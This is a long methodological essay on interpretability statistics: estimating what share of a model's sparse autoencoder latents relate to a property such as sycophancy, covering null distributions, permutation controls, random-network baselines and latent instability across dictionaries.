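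Without their language units, the models could no longer produce sensible text. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did after losing 1% of its units at random. Without its language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating language units that made up just 0.125% of all units caused a large drop on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random units made little difference. The method was less successful for narrower abilities. Ablating units selected for demanding reasoning had a specific effect in only three of ten models, and ablating units selected for understanding other people's beliefs had one in four of the ten.

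*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers a less interesting explanation for the language result. A few outlier neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and models break down if these values are even slightly imprecise. A method that selects neurons by differences in activation may pick the outliers because their values are large, and setting them to zero produces activations that the model never normally has. Welch's t divides by each unit's variation, so size alone would not produce a high score. Still, a random 1% of units is a weak control if the selected 1% contains most of the outliers.

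*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better control for the neurons it selects as specific to one human language. The control shifts random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected neurons. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering a small Qwen model along a direction for Chinese made 99.4% of its output Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length. Some associations clearly identify parts that the model uses, at least for a property as pervasive as language.

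### Estimating a share from intervention effects

The two-groups model doesn't require scores based on association. For sycophancy, F could be the log-odds that the model picks the answer the user favours over the alternative. For each of n prompts, one ablates latent j and records the change in F. The score then has the same form as for matched pairs:

zⱼ = D̄ⱼ / (sⱼ/√n)

where D̄ⱼ is the average change and sⱼ is its standard deviation across prompts. Ablating 16,384 latents one at a time on 450 prompts could take up to 7.4 million runs. Gradients would give approximate changes for all of them with 450 backward passes, and real ablations of a random sample of latents could show how good the approximation is.

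Tukey's objection about exact zeros applies here too, so the estimated share would again rise towards 100% as researchers added prompts. Ablating a latent that fires alters the input to every later layer, so an average effect of exactly zero would be a coincidence. Suppose a latent's effects average 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its z-score would be about 0.2 with 450 prompts and about 2.1 with 45,000, even though removing the latent changes a 50% chance of a sycophantic answer by only 0.025 percentage points.

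It is unclear how many latents have effects this small. Guo and colleagues found an attribution of more than 0.001 standard deviations for 548 of 756 latent-task pairs, but FDFI had selected all of these latents for their association with the output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, ablating top-ranked latents did no more damage than ablating random ones. That suggests the effects are spread across many latents, whereas the random latents in Tiwari and colleagues' study had very little effect.

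It seems better to count latents whose effects exceed a stated threshold, as on the second view. The threshold is easier to choose here because it has a practical meaning. For example, one could count the latents whose removal changes the chance of a sycophantic answer by at least one percentage point.

Averages can also hide effects. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the same latent can affect the output differently in different contexts. If a latent increased sycophancy on political prompts and reduced it by the same amount on arithmetic prompts, its average effect across a mix of the two could be zero.

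Backup pathways can hide the effects of other features. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) caused another to have a larger effect, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across many later layers, though it was imperfect and noisy. Suppose two flattery latents each have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum up to a maximum of 1. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero for both, so neither appears to have an effect. Ablating them together reduces the output to 0. An estimate from single ablations would miss both latents. Testing latents in groups would reveal such effects, but they couldn't be assigned to any single latent.

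The estimate also depends on the edit. Setting a latent to zero does nothing on prompts where it is inactive, but setting it to its average switches it on slightly, so it can have an effect there. Steering can reveal effects of latents that never fire on the contrast set, so it measures what a latent could do rather than what it does. Hanna and colleagues consider averages less harmful than zeros, but prefer to copy in the activation from another prompt, which is a value the model actually produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the edits as doses of different sizes, which is a reason not to pool their results.

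The choice of output matters just as much. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units cannot do any task given in words. Latents for reading English could therefore affect a test of sycophancy without being specific to sycophancy. Comparing each latent's effect on the test with its effect on similar prompts in which the user gives no opinion would exclude some of these latents. Without this comparison, the share based on interventions could easily be larger than the share based on association.

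### When association is the right target

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses a latent. Someone who wants to detect whether a model has recognised a test needs latents that reliably vary with that recognition, even if they have no effect on the answer. Association is also the right measure for finding out what information is present at a layer. Guo and colleagues accept that association and attribution measure different things, but still recommend association scores for finding candidate latents. A claim that a latent contributes to sycophancy, or that switching it off would reduce sycophancy, needs to be tested with an intervention.

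A latent can also change behaviour without being associated with the property. For example, a latent that makes the model agreeable might be equally active on every response in the contrast set. Its association score would then be close to zero, even though removing it would make the model much less sycophantic. So researchers can't calculate the share of latents that change behaviour by discounting the share that are associated with the property. They would have to measure both on the same latents, and could then report how many are associated with the property, how many change the behaviour by more than a stated amount, and how many do both.

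## What scores irrelevant features produce by chance

Every method that turns z-scores into a share or a list depends on the scores that null latents produce by chance. The examples so far have mostly assumed that these scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the estimated share is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose none of the 16,384 latents is relevant to sycophancy, but their z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. With λ = 0.5, Storey's estimator relies on half of all null scores falling between −0.67 and 0.67. Only 46% would fall there, and doubling this gives an estimated null share of 92%. The estimator would therefore wrongly count about 8% of the latents, or 1,300, as relevant.

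If 819 latents were relevant, as in the invented example, the estimate would be about 10%, and most of it would still be error. With the same 819 relevant latents but a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimate would be about −6%. Near a standard deviation of 1, each 1% error in the width of the null distribution changes the estimate by about 0.86 percentage points.

The rival views depend on the null distribution to different degrees. Adaptive shrinkage would attribute the extra width to thousands of weak effects. A strict list is safer. If null scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, a Bonferroni threshold would let through about 0.4 null latents on average, instead of 0.05. Labelling a random sample of latents doesn't require a null distribution.

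The problem is common in genetics. Efron applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate to two datasets, first with the standard normal null and then with an empirical null fitted to the scores near zero. Switching to the empirical null reduced the number of genes selected from 107 to 0 in the breast tumour data that Storey and Tibshirani reanalysed, and increased it from 22 to 180 in a comparison of four men with HIV and four without. The central scores in the breast tumour data have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 to 1.6. If every gene were null with scores that spread out, Storey's estimator would still classify 31% to 35% of genes as relevant. The wide null distribution could therefore account for all of the 33% that Storey and Tibshirani reported.

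### Why latents depart from the standard normal

Most latents are zero most of the time. Suppose there are 900 responses, 450 on each side, and a latent fires on exactly one of them. The difference between its two averages is its one nonzero value divided by 450, and the standard error is the same, so the z-score is always 1 or −1 and the p-value is always 0.32. Because this is below 0.5, Storey's estimator counts every such latent as relevant. Latents that never fire push the estimate the other way. Their z-score is 0/0, and if the software records this as a p-value of 1, the estimator counts each of them as two null latents.

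A latent that fires on k responses can't have a z-score much above √k. With ten responses the limit is about 3.2, so the latent could never pass a Bonferroni threshold, however closely it tracked sycophancy. Many latents may be this rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) imitated the long tail of rare latents in real dictionaries by simulating features whose chance of firing on a token ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. At those rates, about 43% of latents would fire on fewer than 20 tokens in 900 responses of 100 tokens each. It seems sensible to set a minimum number of responses a latent must fire on, such as 20, and to report the share among the latents that meet it.

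Responses built from shared templates are not independent, which usually pushes the estimate up. If each template supplies k responses, all on the same side of the contrast set, and a latent's activity has a correlation of ρ between responses from the same template, the null z-scores have a standard deviation of

√(1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

With ten responses per template, a ρ of only 0.023 makes the standard deviation 1.1. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use when asked what fascinates them. For two of their three models, they drew 100 completions from each of 40 prompts. With 100 completions per prompt, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the standard deviation 1.4. The breast tumour data had a similar flaw. Efron found that, of the eight samples with one of the mutations, the first four were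 strongly correlated with each other, and so were the last four.

If each template contributes equally to both sides and the analysis ignores the pairing, the error has the opposite sign. In the earlier matched-pairs example, the standard deviation was 0.40 for single responses and 0.20 for differences within pairs. Unpaired z-scores for null latents would have a standard deviation of only 0.35, and the estimated share would be far below zero.

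Correlation between latents has no fixed direction. Suppose hundreds of latents respond to exclamation marks, and the sycophantic responses happen to contain a few more of them. The scores of all those latents move away from zero together. In another sample they might all stay close to zero. Efron approximates the resulting width of the null distribution by

σ0² = 1 + √2·A

where A is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation α, and α is the typical size of the correlation between two scores. In the breast tumour data α was 0.153, so an A just one standard deviation above its mean gives a σ0 of 1.10. This variation in width gives Storey's estimate a standard error of about 0.6·α. That is 9 percentage points for an α of 0.153 and 3 points for an α of 0.05, compared with 0.8 points for independent latents. It would be easy to compute α for a dictionary, and anyone who reports a share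 should do so.

This correlation also affects how many null cases end up in a list of discoveries. Efron ran 1,000 simulations with null cases as correlated as the breast tumour genes, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% to each. On average, 9.1% of the cases it selected were null, close to the target, but the share was 3% in the simulations with the narrowest central peaks and 29% in those with the widest. A researcher with only one dataset can still see how wide its peak is.

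Unrecorded differences between the two groups also widen the null distribution, and they raise the estimated share. These gene studies were observational, so the groups may also have differed in age or general health. Sycophantic responses may likewise be longer or more informal than the others.

### Shuffling the labels

One can measure chance directly by shuffling the labels of the contrast set. For matched pairs, the procedure is:

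1. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap its two labels if the coin lands heads.
2. Recompute the z-score of every latent.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times.

Swapping labels within pairs preserves whatever the two responses have in common, and using the same coin tosses for every latent preserves the correlations between latents. If several pairs come from one template, their labels should be swapped together. Running Storey's estimator on each shuffled dataset then shows what shares it gives when the labels are random, and how much those shares vary.

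A latent that fires only once has a z-score of 1 or −1 in every shuffle, so every shuffle is as extreme as the real data and the permutation p-value is always 1. Storey's estimator then counts the latent as two null latents, whereas that latent would count as relevant if its p-value came from the standard normal. Breaking ties at random removes this bias.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen are among the few who have applied a permutation null to SAE latents. In each of 200 shuffles, they recorded the largest difference in average activation that any latent showed between introspective answers and answers to questions about practical matters such as recipes. This sets a threshold for identifying individual latents, but estimating the share of a representation devoted to a property requires the full null distribution. They also shuffled individual completions as though the 100 completions of each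 prompt were independent, so their threshold is probably too low.

Shuffling did not solve the problem in the breast tumour data, where the shuffled scores were close to standard normal but the real scores were spread far more widely. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else that differs between the groups, so the shuffled scores don't reflect hidden differences in age or correlations between samples. Swapping whole templates helps only with the clusters a researcher knows about.

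### Fitting the null to the scores

Efron's empirical null uses the real scores instead. Central matching starts from the fact that, if almost all scores near zero are null and the null distribution is normal with mean δ0 and standard deviation σ0, the logarithm of the smoothed histogram is nearly a parabola there:

log f(z) ≈ constant + (δ0/σ0²)·z − z²/(2σ0²)

The curvature of the fitted parabola gives σ0, its slope at zero then gives δ0, and its height gives π0. For the HIV data, σ0 was 0.75, δ0 was −0.11 and π0 was 0.93. Forcing the null to be standard normal gave a π0 of 1.20, which is impossible for a proportion. MLE fitting gave a π0 of 0.96, so the relevant share was about 7% by the parabola fit and 4% by MLE. Won and colleagues describe a generalisation called mode matching, which can fit other shapes, such as a scaled chi-square, and could be useful for latents whose scores aren't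 normal.

An empirical null makes the results noisier. In Efron's simulations, it doubled or tripled the standard error of the local fdr in the range where researchers decide what to report. For the prostate data, MLE fitting gave a σ0 of 1.06, which Efron considered close enough to 1 for the standard normal to be believable. That is reasonable for naming genes, but the same error matters more when estimating the relevant share. With purely null scores that have a standard deviation of 1.06, Storey's estimator would give a relevant share of about 5%, and the estimate for the prostate data was only 7%. It is hard to say how much of the 7% is error, because the same fitting method gave an average σ0 of 1.04 in simulations where the true value was 1.

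A fitted null can also hide real effects. Efron shows that the fitted null's standard deviation is 1/√(1 − V₀), where V₀ is the variance of the true effects among cases with a z-score of exactly 0. If those cases are all null, V₀ is zero and the standard deviation is 1. Widespread weak effects make V₀ positive, which widens the fitted null and makes those effects look like chance.

For example, suppose all 16,384 latents have real effects, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.46 in units of chance variation. Their z-scores would have a standard deviation of 1.1. The histogram would look the same as in the opening example, in which no latent was relevant and the null distribution was too wide. The true share of relevant latents is 100% in this case and 0% in the opening example, but in both cases the empirical null gives 0% and Storey's estimator gives 8%.

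More data can help distinguish real effects from clustering within templates. With four times as many responses, all from new templates, the real effects would raise the standard deviation to about 1.36, while clustering would leave it at 1.1. This check can't rule out a consistent difference in length between the two sides, because its effect on the scores would grow just as a real effect does.

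### Jin and Cai's Fourier method

Relevant cases with scores near zero distort central matching, and adding more cases doesn't remove the distortion unless the relevant share also shrinks. Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, therefore estimate the null from the high frequencies of the distribution instead of its centre. For a frequency t, they compute

φ(t) = average of exp(i·t·z) over all the scores

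The null cases contribute (1 − π1)·exp(i·δ0·t − σ0²·t²/2). The relevant cases have varied effects, so at high frequencies their contributions are out of step and largely cancel. The size of φ(t) then falls at the rate set by the null alone, which gives

σ0² ≈ −(1/t)·(d/dt) log|φ(t)|

Higher frequencies contain less distortion but more noise. Jin and Cai use the frequency at which |φ(t)| has fallen to m^(−0.1), where m^(−0.1) is 0.38 for m = 16,384 latents. They assume that scores are normal, that fewer than half the cases are relevant, and that relevant scores vary at least as much as null ones.

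In their simulation, 10% of the cases were relevant and the true σ0 was 0.71. The table gives the typical error in σ0, as the root of their mean squared errors:

| Number of scores | Efron's method | Jin and Cai's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 40,000 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| 160,000 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| 640,000 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

With 10,000 scores, errors of this size would move Storey's estimate by about 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points respectively. The design favoured their method somewhat, because the relevant scores had standard deviations between 1 and 1.5, well above that of the null scores, and this extra spread speeds up the cancellation. In another simulation, they made each of 10,000 scores depend on its neighbours. The errors grew as the dependence extended to more neighbours, but stayed fairly small up to about 100. Groups of correlated latents could be much larger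 than that.

The same idea gives an estimate of the share. Once δ0 and σ0 are known, one can compute

ψ(t) = average of cos(t·(z − δ0))·exp(σ0²·t²/2)

On average, a null case contributes 1 to ψ(t), and a case with a true effect of β contributes cos(t·β). As t grows, the cosines cancel and 1 − ψ(t) approaches π1. Jin and Cai average over a range of frequencies and take the largest result. In the invented example, the true share is 5% and Storey's estimator gives 2.6%. A simplified version of Jin and Cai's method with a single frequency, 1.39, would give 4.9% on average, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But this version is more than twice as sensitive as Storey's estimator to the width of the null. If no latent were relevant and the null standard deviation were 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the simplified version would give 18%.

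For the breast tumour data, Jin and Cai estimated a σ0 of 1.53, compared with 1.62 from Efron's method. They then estimated the relevant share with four methods under both nulls. All eight estimates were below 1.3%, and four were zero. The choice between the standard normal and an empirical null therefore mattered far more than the choice of estimator.

### Intervals that reflect the prompts

A team repeating the study would use the same latents but different prompts, so an interval for the share should reflect the variation between prompts. Resampling latents would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. The usual way to resample prompts is the bootstrap, which draws many new sets of the original size, at random with replacement, and repeats the analysis on each.

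The plain bootstrap inflates the estimated share of relevant latents. The original z-scores already contain chance variation and resampling adds more, so the z-scores of null latents have a variance of 2 in the resampled data, instead of 1. Storey's estimator would then give a share of about 27% on average even if no latents were relevant. The jackknife, which leaves out one template at a time and measures how much the estimate moves, seems safer because it changes the data only slightly and avoids most of the inflation.

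Results can depend heavily on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, which are small sets of connections that seem to produce a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its noun. They measured the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a fast approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A share based on intervention effects would use the same kind of scores, so it could also vary with the prompts chosen.

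Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. On average, the connections shared by two of these circuits made up 56% of all the connections in the two combined. With entirely new prompts from the same source, the figure was 79%. New prompts should differ at least as much as resampled ones, so the 56% may overstate ordinary sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. Changing the search settings could matter even more, and in one case it left an overlap of only 9% with a typical circuit. An interval that reflects only variation in the prompts leaves out this uncertainty, so a reported share should come with results for several values of λ and several nulls.

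### Letting the share vary with firing frequency

A single share for the whole dictionary hides differences between kinds of latents. Scott, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *False discovery rate regression*, let the share depend on a covariate, meaning something known about each case before the test. With the logarithm of a latent's firing frequency as the covariate x, the model is

π1(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁·x)))

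and the share for the whole dictionary is the average of π1(x) over all latents. The faster of their two fitting methods works as follows:

1. Choose the null distribution, or fit an empirical one.
2. Estimate the density of relevant scores from all the cases together, ignoring the covariate.
3. Compute the probability that each case is relevant, from its score and the current π1(x).
4. Refit b₀ and b₁ to these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results settle.

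Scott and colleagues applied this regression to 128 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, to find pairs that fired together more often than chance would predict. Their covariates were the distance between two neurons and the similarity of their responses to visual patterns. The standard normal fitted the 8,128 pair scores badly, so they used an empirical null. The regression found about 50% more pairs than a standard analysis. In simulations with fairly strong effects and a useful covariate, it raised the fraction of relevant cases found from about 22% to between 29% and 34%. With a useless covariate it did little harm, although the false discovery rate rose to about 11%, above the 10% target.

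Firing frequency is harder to use as a covariate than distance. The model assumes that null scores have the same distribution at every x, and that relevant scores do too. But the z-scores of a rare latent are discrete, and they are smaller than those of a common latent whose activity differs by the same proportion. The fitted share would probably be lower for rare latents even if they were relevant just as often. Fitting a separate null distribution for each range of frequencies would help with the discreteness but not with the smaller scores.

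### Chance differences and wrong comparisons

Even a perfect null distribution would not show that the latents are about sycophancy. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the "keys" latent in the audit of GPT-2 small, and larger samples and better nulls only make such a latent look more convincing.

Two controls can give very different p-values for the same result and both be correct, because they make different comparisons. Efron describes a group of 15 related genes with an average z-score of 0.84. When he compared it with other genes, using random groups of 15, the p-value was 0.002. When he compared it with chance, by shuffling the patients' labels, the p-value was 0.048. The second is larger because the 15 genes are correlated, so their average varies more than that of a random group.

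A sycophancy share can be compared with the shares the same method gives for random labels, which mean nothing, and for a matched control property, which is another real difference between texts. For the control, one could divide similar responses by length or formality, with as many on each side as in the sycophancy split, and estimate that property's share. If the method gave 7% for sycophancy and 6% for formality, the 7% would be unremarkable, even if both were far above the shares for random labels.

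A randomised network controls for the effect of training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it did not correct for multiple tests. In the paper's example, uncorrected tests on a BERT language model with random weights find activity patterns related to the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests removes this result, but not those in harder cases.

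In one of the harder cases, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 reviews from every layer of the ordinary, trained BERT much better than guessing. The paper then compares these probes with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using the p-value

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

No layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies, except on parts of speech, where only the middle layers were. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and remains after a pass through random layers.

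Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found something similar for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

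The latents themselves did differ. In randomised models they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while in trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what random networks contain. Their result means that a good description score doesn't show a latent reflects anything the model learned.

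An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model could also give a relevant share for sycophancy, and it might well be large. If the sycophantic responses contain different words from the others, token-specific latents will differ between the two sets, which makes them relevant by the definition of π1. The share from a random network therefore shows how large a share the text alone can produce, and a trained model's share should exceed it before anyone attributes the share to what the model has learned. Because the token-specific latents are relevant by definition, the random network's share is not a null distribution, and it would be wrong to compute p-values for single latents from it.

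Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on ordinary models but kept some parts, such as the decoder directions, at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). If such a dictionary also gave the same relevant share, the share would be weak evidence about the directions an SAE learns.

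### A calibration test

A null distribution is adequate for this purpose if the whole procedure gives a share near zero when the true share is zero. Researchers can test this using only responses without sycophancy. They would assign whole templates at random to two groups, with the same number of templates and responses as in the real contrast set, and then run every step, including fitting any null and computing the interval. Over many random assignments, the estimates should average within about one percentage point of zero, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should include zero. Dividing the responses by writer or topic instead would show how large a share a wrong comparison can produce.

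An empirical null that absorbed every real effect would easily pass this test, so the test needs a second part. In the same data, one could pick 819 latents at random and raise or lower their non-zero values on one side, by amounts ranging from weak to strong. The estimated share should then be near 5% or, for Storey's estimator, near the lower value that its known bias predicts. The test reuses recorded activations, so it needs no new model runs, but nobody seems to have published one for SAE latents.

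## Whether latents are stable units to count

The share of latents relevant to a property also means little if it depends mainly on the SAE's training. Researchers can train many different SAEs on the same model. If those SAEs give very different shares, the share reflects the choice of SAE at least as much as the model.

### Splitting

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A wider SAE may learn nine latents, one for each combination. The blue square then activates only one, and training favours this because the loss penalises active latents.

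A contrast set might have blue shapes on one side and red and green shapes on the other, with squares, circles and triangles equally common on both sides. In the small dictionary, the three colour latents differ between the sides and the three shape latents don't, so the relevant share is 50%. In the wide dictionary, every latent includes a colour, so all nine differ and the share is 100%, even though the model is the same.

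A wider dictionary can also lower the share. If it splits a mathematics latent into one for algebra and one for geometry but leaves the flattery latent whole, flattery becomes a smaller part of the total. The true share stays the same only if relevant and null latents split at the same rate, and even then the estimate changes. Suppose every latent in the invented example splits into four that fire on different responses, so the dictionary grows from 16,384 latents to 65,536. Each new latent fires a quarter as often as the original, which halves its expected z-score. The scores of relevant latents would then follow N(0,2) instead of N(0,5), and Storey's estimate would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%, although the true share is 5% in both dictionaries.

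In practice, a larger SAE adds new latents as well as splitting those of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding all the unmatched latents to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information that it had missed. Most of the other latents largely duplicated what it already had.

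Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a wide dictionary to see what the latents were made of. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. These breakdowns are incomplete, since the approximation captured only about 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, if we used a contrast set about Germany to find relevant latents, we might well count the Einstein latent, along with latents for any other German physicists the dictionary was wide enough to include.

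Results also depend on whether one counts neurons or latents. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, identified the 80 units of Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of the top neurons, compared with about 18% of the top latents in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and a smaller share in a dictionary of 65,000.

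### Absorption and dead latents

Sometimes a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma-2-2B latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, so the "short" latent had absorbed the general one's role for that word.

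With absorption, an SAE needs one fewer active latent, as it does with the nine colour-shape latents. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when one feature fired only alongside another, but not when the features were independent. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption could change both how many latents count as relevant to sycophancy and which ones do. Suppose a general latent for agreeing with the user fires on 90 of 450 sycophantic responses and 45 of 450 others, which gives a z-score of about 4.2. In another dictionary, five specific latents, for agreement about diets, investments and so on, each fire in place of the general latent on nine of the sycophantic responses. The general latent now fires on 45 responses on each side, so its z-score is 0, while each specific latent has a z-score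 of about 3. The count has risen from one to five, and it no longer includes the general latent, which best matched the concept.

Latents also miss cases for other reasons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activate a latent, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and measured what fraction of those activated it. They call this fraction the latent's sensitivity. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Sensitivity fell with width in all seven types of SAE they tested. The generated texts were reasonable tests, because people judged 79% of those that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

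A drop in average sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.86 would matter much less than splitting. If the misses were random, it would reduce a typical z-score by only about 4%. But Tian and colleagues calculated these averages after excluding latents that were rare or that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. Even among the 1,347 latents with good descriptions in one of the widest dictionaries, 82 missed at least half of the similar texts.

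Leaving out dead latents, which never fire, can change the share substantially. In the invented example, it would rise from 5% to 14% if 65% of the dictionary were dead. But the line between dead and rarely active latents is arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) marks a latent as dead during training if it has not fired for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would usually count as dead by this rule. The paper's training method then tries to revive dead latents by using them to reconstruct what the active ones missed, so the number of dead latents depends partly on the training recipe.

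### Random seeds

Dictionaries can differ even when only the random initialization changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. Only 42% of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no such partner in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared just 30% of their latents.

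Leask and colleagues found a much higher figure, 94%, for GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. The type of SAE probably explains much of the difference. Leask and colleagues used SAEs that penalised the total size of the entries, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable in a direct comparison.

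Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and computed how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

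Few of the unstable latents recurred individually, but as a group they covered much the same directions in every dictionary, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, because there are many ways to divide up a plane.

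This instability is therefore a bigger problem for listing the relevant latents than for estimating their share. Two dictionaries could divide the same plane differently and still have equal numbers of relevant latents. If 10% of latents were unstable and the relevant share among them varied between 0% and 10% from seed to seed, the overall share would vary by one percentage point, or by 3.5 points if 35% were unstable. None of these seed studies tested this directly by estimating the relevant share for each dictionary. Public dictionaries may not allow that test, since Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

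The effect of dictionary width on stability is also hard to predict. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between wider dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the fraction of unstable latents from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

One remedy is to build the dictionary from latents that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Stability may also help to separate what a model learned from what is already in the text. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared.

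### What the dictionary leaves out

Counting latents leaves out the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was about 11% of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error, e = x − x̂, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, which means much of the error is systematic.

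Wider dictionaries reduce the error, but may leave part of it unchanged. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear function could not predict remained a roughly constant fraction of the activation's variance as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE trained on this part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a wider SAE could learn. Adding it back to the reconstruction still improved the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size.

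It is easy to check how much of a property lies in the error. Since x = D·f + c + e, the difference d between the average activations on the two sides of the contrast set splits exactly into two parts:

d = D·Δf + Δe

Here Δf and Δe are the differences in the average latents and the average error. The fraction of the difference that the dictionary does not capture is d·Δe/‖d‖². If this fraction is 0.3, the latents account for only 70% of the difference in activations, and the relevant share should be reported with that caveat.

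### Other measures of how much

One alternative is to weight latents by how often they fire. If ωⱼ is the fraction of tokens on which latent j is active, then

weighted share = Σ ωⱼ over relevant latents / Σ ωⱼ over all latents

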